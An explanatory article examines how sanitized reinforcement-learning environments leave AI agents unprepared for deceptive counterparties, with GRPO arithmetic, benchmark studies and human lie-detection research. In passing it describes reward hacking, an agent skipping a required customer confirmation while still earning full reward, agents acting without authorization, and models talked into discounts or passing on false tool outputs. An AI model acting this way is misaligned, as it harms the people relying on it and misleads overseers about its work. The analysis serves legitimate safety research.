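# What sanitized reinforcement learning environments fail to teach AI agents about adversarial settings

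## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and what makes one sanitized?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using software tools and exchanging messages. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The model practices in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a mock web shop, a copy of a spreadsheet program or the order system of an invented company. The environments that researchers have published tend to be sanitized, meaning that tools return true information and nobody tries to cheat the agent. Companies, however, deploy agents where sellers exaggerate, customers invent complaints, and some rules hold only because people choose to follow them.

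### From task to reward

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building companies for Epoch AI, a research group. They distinguish the environment from the task. The environment is the set of actions the model can take, plus whatever determines their effects, such as files, settings and the state of a simulated application. A task pairs a prompt that states an objective with a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. A single environment, such as a copy of Excel, can support hundreds of tasks.

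In an invented episode, the environment is a company's purchasing portal, and the prompt tells the agent to buy 200 office chairs with mesh backs and armrests, for delivery by 1 March, for no more than $60,000 in total. The agent also receives the company's purchasing rules, one of which requires a manager's approval for any order above $50,000. It first asks for the list of tools and finds four, which let it search the catalogue, read a vendor's record, request approval and place an order. Each tool is a short program that reads or changes a database.

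The agent searches and gets three offers. One vendor has the right chair at $310, which comes to $62,000 and exceeds the budget. Another charges $240 for a chair without armrests. The third has the right chair at $285, with 400 in stock and delivery in ten days. The agent tries to order 200 of these for $57,000, but the order tool returns an error because the approval number is missing. The agent requests approval from a simulated manager, which is a few lines of code, receives a number, and places the order. It then writes a closing message. The grader compares the database before and after, finds one new order with the right vendor, quantity and approval number, and gives a reward of 1. The program then restores the database to its starting state.

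A single success teaches the model very little, because the training procedure learns by comparing attempts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, run 16 attempts at each task in separate copies of the environment. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (R − m) / s

Here R is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts buy the right chairs and score 1, while the other 12 overspend, forget the armrests or run out of turns and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts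 less likely. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, an unnecessary step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that made it succeed.

If all 16 attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. So several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

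### What sanitizing takes away

An environment is sanitized if its information is reliable, no party works against the agent, and the software enforces every rule relevant to the task. The chair episode meets all three conditions. A real purchase differs from it in at least five ways.

The third vendor's listing of 400 chairs cannot be false, because the portal has no separate record of what is in the warehouse. To make a vendor that lies, a designer would have to store both the real stock and the listed stock, and let them differ. The simulated vendor also has no interests, since it is just a name and a price, whereas a real seller wants a high price and may want to get rid of a bad batch. The simulated vendor doesn't adapt either. A real seller who notices that a buyer never asks for a second quote may charge more next time, but the portal's price is $285 on every attempt.

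The order tool also enforces the approval rule, so the agent can't forget it. In many companies nothing would stop an unapproved purchase, and a buyer in a hurry could split it into two orders of $28,500, each under the threshold, without anyone noticing. A deposit paid to a vendor who vanishes is also lost permanently, while the worst result in the episode is a low score, followed by a reset.

An environment can lack some of these elements and keep others, so sanitizing is a matter of degree. Noise should not count as deception, though. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, describes a research agent, Step-DeepResearch, whose developers inject errors into 5 to 10% of its tool use during training. That can teach an agent to cope with unreliable software, but it is poor preparation for a swindler, who makes sure that nothing looks like an error. Lee also describes an exception to the usual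 reset. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company with 164 database tables, actions in one task affect what the agent finds in later tasks.

### Why designers prefer it this way

Most of the reasons for sanitizing an environment concern scoring. If a task has exactly one correct end state, a program can grade it almost instantly and give the same grade every time. For *τ-bench*, a customer-service suite from the company Sierra, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible under the shop's rules. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find the ambiguous ones. A haggling vendor would reintroduce ambiguity, because a good price would depend on what the vendor might have accepted, which could change from one run to the next.

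Bad scoring is also expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality. They said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an outside estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during training, so a faulty task can waste more in computing than it cost to build.

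Some evidence suggests that consistency improves training. Wang and colleagues compared their coded environments with a version in which a language model made up the tools' responses, keeping the tasks and tools the same. On BFCLv3, a test of tool use, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after training in the coded environments and 52.5 after training with made-up responses. It scored 53.8 with no extra training. The gap was much smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.2 with the coded environments and 67.7 with made-up responses. The comparison covered only tools, but a vendor played by a language model would probably introduce some of the same inconsistency.

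Safety is another reason to train agents in simulation rather than on live systems. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 attempts per training step for up to 96 steps, or nearly 100,000 attempts at most, and a large share of them failed. On a live purchasing portal, many of those failures would be real orders for the wrong chairs. Practice against real fraudsters would be worse, because the agent would be risking someone's money as it learned.

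### What the published suites contain

Wang and colleagues' own suite, Agent World Model, is a good test of the description because it is meant for training and its construction is public. A language model started from the names of 100 popular websites and wrote 1,000 scenarios, then ten tasks for each, then the databases, tools and checking code. The environments average 35 tools each. One scenario is a procurement and vendor portal similar to the one in the chair episode.

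Agent World Model includes no deliberate deception. The suite does not target conversation, and sellers and customers exist as database records, so there is almost no one who could lie to an agent. False information still appears by accident. In a sample of 100 environments, 74% contained at least one bug, and about 4% of training attempts ran into an error in the environment. Wang and colleagues state that they did not test agents against deliberately corrupted records, malicious tool outputs or prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in content it reads.

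It is less clear whether an agent can break a rule there without penalty. The strictest rules concern form, and a malformed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Otherwise a language model, aided by code that compares the database before and after the attempt, awards 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for anything else. The model is instructed to judge whether the agent did the task, and it has no separate verdict for a task done improperly. The agent also starts every episode already logged in, so training does not directly cover who may see or change what. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an over-eager agent could therefore access data without authorization or make irreversible changes.

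The suite also leaves out tasks that an agent should decline. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a format reward that always encourages tool use. The smaller and larger models' scores barely changed, so this is only weak evidence.

τ-bench adds a second party. The agent works for a shop or an airline, follows a written policy, and talks to a customer played by a language model. Yao and colleagues built it as a test, but the same kind of setting serves for training: *MUA-RL* (2025) puts simulated users into the RL loop. The customers' interests can conflict mildly with the policy, as when one asks to change a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change. As for lying, the printed sample scripts include a customer who is in debt, sad and very brief, and another who volunteers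 nothing unless asked. Neither sets out to cheat the company. That does not settle the matter for all 165 tasks, and the airline's policy does tell the agent to confirm the facts before compensating anyone for a cancelled flight.

τ-bench is less sanitized than the chair episode in how it handles rules. The software enforces some of them: a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Others appear only in the policy, where the airline's cancellation rules carry the warning "The API does not check these for the agent". The software doesn't stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket, but the reward is then 0 because the final database differs from the expected one. At least one rule is enforced by neither the software nor the grader. The agent must describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can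 skip this step and still earn full reward, so training on that score would give an agent no incentive to ask.

The successor suite, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. Annotators checked the simulated customers' turns against their instructions and found far fewer errors in the new domain, which the paper credits to a design that "tightly constrains user behavior". This is a sensible way to get a reliable measurement, but it treats improvisation by the customer as a defect, although improvising is a large part of what a swindler does.

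Even honest human customers are harder for an agent to serve than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers gave more of the relevant details at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% for people. The participants were role-playing from the same scripts and had no money at stake, so the difference reflects the ordinary difficulty of dealing with people. The study does not measure how much harder a customer determined to cheat would make the task.

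The same participants often disagreed with the grader. They judged 33% of the conversations that earned full reward to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of those that earned nothing to be successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in the τ-bench tasks. But a reward that differs this often from customers' judgments is a poor measure of success, even when everyone is honest.

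Some public environments include opponents, mostly in games. OpenEnv's *Environments*, the catalogue of an open-source project, lists chess with configurable opponents and a suite of multi-agent games. One entry, for a medical safety benchmark, mentions adversarial prompts. The entries for calendar and Git tools mention no adversary, but the descriptions are only about a line long, so this is weak evidence that those environments lack one.

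This is only a partial guide to how the leading laboratories train their agents, because they disclose little about their own environments. Barber and Denain describe a market that "remains largely behind closed doors", and report that laboratories build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even the companies that sell environments do not always know how their customers use them. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen group have both described methods for generating environments, but Wang and colleagues note that neither released the environments. A laboratory could already be training its agents against lying suppliers, and outsiders could not tell from the public suites.

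## Why does practice without opponents leave agents unprepared for them?

Practice in sanitized environments can leave an agent unprepared for opponents because it gives the agent no reason to learn to spot cheating and can train it to stop looking. Both effects follow from how the training update is calculated.

### Behavior that never changes the reward

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used in the chair-buying example, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The update can therefore only favor some attempts over others. Training consistently encourages or discourages a behavior only if the attempts that include it score differently from those that don't.

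Of the 16 attempts to buy chairs, 4 succeed. Suppose the agent looks for outside evidence that the vendor exists in 8 of the 16. The vendor is always genuine, so searching doesn't affect success, and on average 2 of those 8 attempts succeed. Their advantages are then 2 × 1.73 for the successes and 6 × −0.58 for the failures, which cancel out. If 3 of the 4 successes in a particular group happen to include a search, the total is about +2.3, and the update makes searching slightly more common. But the next group is as likely to have the opposite effect, so the habit may drift without the reward consistently favoring or discouraging it.

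If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, even this noise disappears. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual monitoring misses the problem, because the loss and accuracy curves look stable even though the updates no longer change the agent. On those curves, an agent that trusts every vendor and always succeeds looks fully trained.

An agent may keep a skill even if training never rewards it. Developers often penalize the agent for moving too far from the starting model, which tends to preserve habits that the reward ignores. The agent may then be deployed with whatever wariness it had before RL. But the environment can't give it practice in telling a fraudulent vendor from an honest one, because it contains no fraudulent vendors.

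### When caution costs something

Caution is more vulnerable when it has a price. Suppose an agent pays invoices. Checking an invoice costs 0.02 in reward, for the time and tool calls. Paying a fraudulent invoice loses 1, and a check catches 80% of frauds. If a share p of the invoices is fraudulent, the expected loss per invoice is:

without checking: p

with checking: 0.02 + 0.2p

If a fraction p of invoices are fraudulent, checking is worthwhile when 0.02 + 0.2p is less than p, which means when p is above 2.5%. If 5% of invoices are fraudulent when the agent is in use, the average loss per invoice is 0.05 without checking and 0.03 with it. In a sanitized environment p is zero, so each check adds a loss of 0.02 and prevents none. An agent that learns to skip the check there has learned the best policy for that environment, but it will lose more than an agent that checks when 5% of invoices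 are fraudulent.

Even a penalty of 0.02 for checking can strongly discourage it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts pay a genuine invoice correctly, and half of them check it first. The rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attempts that skipped the check get an advantage of +1, and those that checked get −1. A penalty of 0.002 would have nearly the same effect, because the size of the penalty cancels out. If only one attempt in the group checks, its advantage is about −3.9. The pressure against checking is strongest on tasks that the agent has otherwise mastered, because other mistakes increase the standard deviation. When it is 0.43, as in the chair example, a penalty of 0.02 shifts the advantage by only about 0.05.

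Adding fraud at a realistic rate might therefore not be enough. Suppose 1 task in 20 contains a fraudulent invoice, and half the attempts at every task include a check. The attempts with a check have an average advantage of about +0.8 on the fraudulent task and −1 on each of the 19 honest tasks. The net update discourages checking, even though checking is worthwhile at that rate of fraud. In this idealized case, more than half the tasks would have to contain a fraud before the update favored checking. Real training is probably less lopsided, since other mistakes widen the spread of rewards on the honest tasks. A designer could also reduce the imbalance by putting many invoices into each task or by not dividing by that spread.

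How much of this happens in practice depends on whether checks can lower the agent's score. If a grader only compares databases, an extra lookup doesn't affect the score unless it makes the agent run out of turns.

The clearest evidence that training can remove caution comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on solvable problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The model trained on this mix declined 85% of the time, but its accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to seven points, depending on the test. They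 used an RL algorithm other than GRPO, so the loss of caution does not depend on GRPO's group formula.

The fix also appeared to extend to factual questions with no answer, which the same model declined 99% of the time, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the model may have become reluctant to answer factual questions of any kind. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and it is easier to design a problem with a missing number than a convincing lie.

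The same repair mostly failed against false information. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used GRPO to reward correct answers both when search results were accurate and when they were corrupted. One model's rate of repeating the false content fell from 83.1% to 80.6%, and the rates of two others rose slightly. This reward did depend on resisting false results, so a missing signal can't be the whole explanation. The models may have resisted too rarely for many GRPO groups to contain a useful contrast, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

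Training in clean environments can leave agents unprepared even for ordinary unreliability, when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), standard RL raised scores in clean settings, but the gains shrank substantially when users were ambiguous and tools returned imperfect results. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, attributes this kind of weakness to the common practice of training agents on curated instructions in stable environments.

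### Maloo's argument about reactions

In February 2026, the newsletter Latent Space published *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay by Ankit Maloo, who works on RL for real-world agents. Maloo argues that developers train language models on how a text looks to a rater, whereas human experts learn from how other people react to what they do.

Maloo opens with an example in which a new employee asks ChatGPT to write a message asking Priya, an overloaded designer, to review some mockups. The draft is polite and tells her there is no rush. A friend outside the company approves. A colleague who knows Priya predicts that she will put the message below fifteen others that have deadlines, and suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday to discuss one specific problem. Like the friend, the raters who judge a model's answers never see what happens when the message arrives. Maloo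 thinks their judgments favor polite and accommodating text, which is a liability when the recipient is looking for weakness.

This argument fits chatbots better than agents trained in RL environments. The grader in the chair episode checks whether the right order is in the database, regardless of how the agent's messages read. It does grade an outcome, but no one else's reaction can change that outcome, so the argument still applies to agents in this amended form.

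Maloo explains the difference with chess and poker. Chess players both see the whole board, so a program can search for the best move without knowing anything about its opponent. Poker players hide their cards, and their bets also signal, truthfully or falsely, what they hold. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) draws the same contrast in announcing that Google DeepMind had added poker and Werewolf, a social deduction game, to its public benchmarks. Maloo groups programming, mathematics and invoice matching with chess, and negotiation and litigation with poker. Invoice matching fits poorly in the chess group, because it resembles chess only as long as nobody sends false invoices. He acknowledges that many jobs have a chess-like technical core but become more like poker in their daily setting.

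His main example of good poker play supports a slightly different conclusion from his own. Pluribus, a program that beat professional players, calculated how it would act with every hand it might hold and balanced its bets so that opponents could learn little from them. Such play requires low exploitability, meaning that even an opponent who knew the strategy could gain little. The program needs no insight into who its opponents are. An agent might likewise protect itself with a sound routine, such as confirming any change of bank details by phone, without understanding the person trying to cheat it.

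Maloo breaks adversarial competence into four steps:

1. Notice that the situation is strategic, even when it appears friendly.
2. Work out who is involved and what each party wants.
3. Predict how they will read a move and adapt to it.
4. Pick an action that holds up under any of their likely reactions.

Maloo thinks good prompting can get a model through the last three steps. He considers noticing the hardest step because a model has no built-in distinction between a cooperative task and one that only looks cooperative. Customers exploited something like this gap in Project Vend, Anthropic's trial of its model Claude as a shopkeeper, when they talked Claude into discounts. Maloo says telling a model to negotiate aggressively doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then follows one consistent strategy that an opponent can discover by probing.

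He proposes that agents practice with self-interested parties who react, and he calls intelligence "the wrong axis to look at". He concedes in a footnote that such practice is hard to arrange, because nobody knows whether an email was good until the negotiation closes.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the central claim fairly directly in *Loyal Agents*. They trained small models to act for a client without revealing facts the other side could use, such as the client's budget. A second language model played the other side. It read each reply and tried to reconstruct the client's private facts, and the more it recovered, the lower the trained model's reward. They also trained a version without this opponent, in which a judge compared each reply directly with a list of the private facts. That version leaked 22.6 percentage points more. Grading replies by what an opponent could infer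 thus worked better than grading the text itself, although the comparison somewhat favored the first method because the final test measured leakage the same way.

### Can models infer what they never practiced?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about deceit before RL begins, including court records, fraud warnings and books on negotiation, so they should be able to recognize a swindle without having fallen for one. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made a more general version of this argument in reply to Maloo, saying that a model can't predict language well without modeling the world it describes. Others answered that some skills, such as riding a bicycle, can't be learned from books.

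Maloo argues that text leaves out the most important part. An investor who publishes a thesis does not publish the size of the position, the timing of the trades or what would happen if the thesis proved wrong. But Maloo grants that models could catch up by brute force. His editor made a similar point on Hacker News, writing that models can learn such things from text, but too inefficiently for it to be practical. This claim about efficiency is much weaker than the essay's title suggests.

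The investor example also favors Maloo, since investors have good reason to hide their methods. Fraud is better documented, because victims, prosecutors and journalists describe how a scheme worked, what the victim overlooked and how much it cost. A model has probably learned a lot about invoice fraud from such accounts, but that knowledge is of little use if later training has taught it to pay invoices without checking them. The appeal to pretraining is therefore a stronger reply to the claim that models lack knowledge about adversaries than to the claim that they lack the habit of checking for them.

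One commenter also doubted the example of Priya, saying she would know that the sender was new and would read "no rush" as politeness. Maloo reports no trial of the two messages, so the example rests on the colleague's prediction.

The claim that intelligence is not the remedy is also not backed by an experiment, and later results count against its strongest form. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) used a program to generate 50 two-player betting games with hidden information, so that models were very unlikely to have seen them before. Twelve models played about 40,000 matches, and newer and larger models generally did better. Ten of the models also played 27 of the games against an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a decision as good as any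 available against that opponent 99.1% of the time. These models may have practiced poker in training, but they had to work out the new games from a rulebook.

Still, the games leave out much of what worries Maloo. The rulebook states that the game is a contest, so the models don't have to work that out, which is his first step. Each match is a single deal, and the models have no memory of earlier matches, so an opponent has little chance to probe a model and adapt. Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is also a limited achievement, since a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random.

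The models were less impressive at inferring an opponent's strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had them play against programs with fixed strategies and, in five games, scored the results from 0 (the worst possible reply) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when they could read the program's strategy, but 0.81 and 0.71 when they couldn't. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because no player can fully exploit an unknown strategy. But across the tournament, models that reasoned more about the opponent in games that called for it did not win more either.

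Results from a word game also support Maloo. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) gave models a secret word from a list of about twelve and asked for a short hint. The hint had to show an ally who knew the word that the model knew it too, without letting an eavesdropper guess it. For "hat", a good hint is "rabbit". The score rises when the ally recognizes the hint and falls when the eavesdropper guesses the word. People scored 59 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 21 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22. Both models did worse than the smaller Gemma-3-27B, which scored 35, and worse than simply giving a synonym for the category, which scored 28. Claude's hints were useful to the ally but made the word far too easy for the eavesdropper to guess.

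General ability did not help in this game, although newer models might do better. One weakness of the scoring is that less capable language models played both the ally and the eavesdropper, so a hint that was too subtle for them would have scored badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 because neither the ally nor the eavesdropper could work out much from its hints, which might have been too subtle for them.

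Stronger models do clearly better in tasks closer to office work. Without any training by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% of the client's exploitable information and GPT-5.5 leaked 19%, while three small open models leaked 37 to 58%. Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models to protect such information, so these results don't show that the models inferred the skill.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, by training it on mathematics, a chess-like subject, and then measuring how well it protected a client. After training on grade-school problems alone, the model was better at mathematics but worse at keeping information private and resisting manipulation. A second mathematics course slightly improved its privacy score but made it considerably easier to manipulate. This is about the most direct test of Maloo's claim available,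 and its results support his claim, but a model with 4 billion parameters is a poor guide to the strongest ones. He is probably right that these skills don't arrive automatically with general ability, but he is wrong if he means that ability makes no difference.

His view that noticing is the hardest step has less support. Huang and colleagues also prompted the models to reason explicitly about loyalty to the client. If the main obstacle were failing to notice that the situation is strategic, this prompt should remove most of the leakage. It roughly halved Llama-3.1-8B's leakage, from 37% to 19%, but barely changed that of the other two small models, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with the prompt.

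Other agents notice a problem but carry on. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Think passed on a false result from a calculation tool. The model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of these runs and contained the correct value in 64%. The model failed when choosing what to do about its doubts, which is closer to Maloo's fourth step than to his first. The comparison is inexact because the recognition he has in mind involves detecting motives, and a faulty calculator has none.

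## When do people learn to handle deception, and when does the skill transfer?

People also struggle with opponents who hide what they are doing, and psychologists have studied this for much longer than anyone has studied it in AI agents. Their research suggests that experience alone rarely makes people good at spotting deception, that most training helps only a little, and that people often fail to apply a lesson in a new setting.

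### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition. The setting must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

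Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, because buildings tend to show some sign before they collapse and commanders see many fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because share prices already reflect public information.

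A setting can be uncertain and still meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein count poker as highly valid because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. So having an opponent doesn't by itself prevent learning. But poker players get an unusual amount of feedback, since someone wins the chips at the end of every hand. Even so, a player who folds to a bluff usually never sees the opponent's cards and doesn't find out that folding was a mistake.

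The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that a kind environment, such as a meteorologist's, gives accurate feedback. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or biased. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm his hunch but didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself, and each new case seemed to prove his skill.

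Hogarth and two colleagues later defined a learning environment as kind if it closely matches the setting where people use what they have learned, and wicked if it doesn't. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, uses this definition and argues that engineers should build kind systems.

A sanitized RL environment is about as kind as an environment can be by Hogarth's earlier definition, provided the grader works, because every attempt gets a quick and accurate score. By the later definition, it is wicked for any agent that will go on to meet fraudsters. The quick feedback helps the agent learn faster that vendors' records are true, but it will then work in a place where some of them are false.

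In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He found expertise in groups such as astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and livestock judges. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. The tasks that people master tend to be repetitive, provide feedback and concern things that stay the same. The tasks that experienced people still do poorly mostly involve predicting human behavior.

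Several of the weaker professions also deal with people who have reason to mislead them, such as defendants and job applicants. Deception can't be the whole explanation, since a stockbroker can pick bad shares without anybody lying. Auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, which allows a closer comparison. According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but do much less well with indications of fraud. That would fit deception being the problem, but the evidence for the split is a personal communication from Shanteau, so it deserves limited weight.

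### How a deceiver spoils cues and feedback

A deceiver interferes with both conditions. A weakened wall cracks whether or not firefighters know what the cracks mean. But once clerks learn to look for spelling mistakes, a forger who finds out will correct the spelling, and the cue will stop working.

The damage to feedback is probably worse. Suppose a clerk approves or rejects invoices. If the clerk rejects a genuine invoice, the vendor complains within days. If the clerk pays a false one, the account looks settled, and the mistake may not surface until an audit, if ever. Ordinary experience could therefore make the clerk more trusting over time, even if the office loses money to fraud every month.

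People's accounts of how they discovered lies are consistent with this. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, cite research in which people rarely credited anything the liar did at the time. They found out days, weeks or even months later, with the help of physical evidence or third parties. By then it would be hard to remember what the liar said and how, so discovering a lie may teach people little about how to spot the next one.

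### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges saw, heard or read strangers' statements, typically half of them false, and had to decide on the spot without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe the statements.

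These figures imply that a hunch that someone is lying is nearly useless when lies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false. A judge with average accuracy would doubt about 24 of the lies and about 370 of the truths. Lies would then make up 6% of the doubted statements, compared with 5% of all statements. The calculation assumes that people stay equally suspicious when lies are rare, which they may not.

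In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no better at detecting lies than people without that background who assessed the same statements. Across the wider literature, the professionals accepted 52% of statements as true, compared with 56% for others, so their experience seems to have made them somewhat more suspicious but no more accurate.

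Mostly reading text probably doesn't make agents worse at detecting deception. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker, and better than people who watched silent video.

People may do poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in a series of meta-analyses and attributed the poor results mostly to the lack of good signs. An earlier review of 158 possible cues found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a stranger's manner offers hardly any valid cues, so no amount of practice would make someone an expert at reading it.

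The judges in these experiments also couldn't use the methods that usually expose lies, which are looking things up, asking a third party and waiting. The 54% therefore measures how well people can judge a statement by itself, and it is little evidence of how well they would do if they were free to investigate. An agent that can search a company register should do so instead of trying to sense dishonesty in a vendor's email.

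Training makes people somewhat better at detecting deception. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained controls. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Accuracy on lies rose by 0.42, while accuracy on truths barely changed. The true effect may be smaller, since the unpublished studies showed a gain of only 0.20.

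The content of the training mattered more than most other features. Lessons about what people say, such as the greater detail in truthful accounts, produced a gain of 0.65, while lessons about body language and tone of voice produced a gain of 0.28. Telling people whether each judgment had been right produced a gain of 0.19, which disappeared when Hauch and colleagues left out one unusual study. They suggest that these participants learned whether they were right but not which signs to use. Three studies that combined lessons about body language or voice with feedback reported larger gains of about 0.5 to 1.5, but their results varied too much for a meaningful average.

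An RL agent also receives a reward for an outcome without an explanation. When Yang and colleagues tried to train models against corrupted search results, the models repeated false content about as often as before, which looks similar. The resemblance is only suggestive, because an RL agent gets far more attempts than the students in these studies, whose training typically lasted about half an hour.

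People who can't learn reliable cues may still do better by following a consistent rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professional judgment with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same case. But they add that a formula needs conditions that are unlikely to change in ways that make it obsolete. A swindler who discovers the formula has a strong incentive to change those conditions.

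### What rarity does to vigilance

Most invoices are legitimate, so a clerk checking for fraud, like an airport screener checking for weapons, is looking for something rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

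Some of these misses are motor errors, which people catch if they can correct their last response. Motor errors can't explain the results for experts, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) inserted the same breast cancers into two sets of mammograms. Expert readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. Since the cancers were the same, the difference came from how the readers searched or decided.

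The effect appears to depend on how often people see each kind of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a clerk who sees plenty of duplicate invoices might still miss a rare one with altered bank details.

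The remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased detection of the rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. In 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still described the problem as particularly stubborn.

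Part of this neglect is sensible because, as the invoice calculation showed, checking stops being worthwhile when fraud is rare enough. But people seem to adjust more to how often a target appears than to how much harm missing one would do.

### A field trial of phishing training

Phishing emails are probably the nearest human counterpart to the hostile messages an agent might receive. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on an eight-month randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees about once a month, using ten different messages in all. Employees who clicked the link in an email saw a training page, except for a control group, who saw an ordinary error message. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise,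 and either generic or based on the email the employee had just fallen for.

Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The message mattered far more. The least effective messages fooled 1 or 2% of recipients, while others fooled as many as 30%. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between how recently employees had completed the hospital's annual security course and how likely they were to click.

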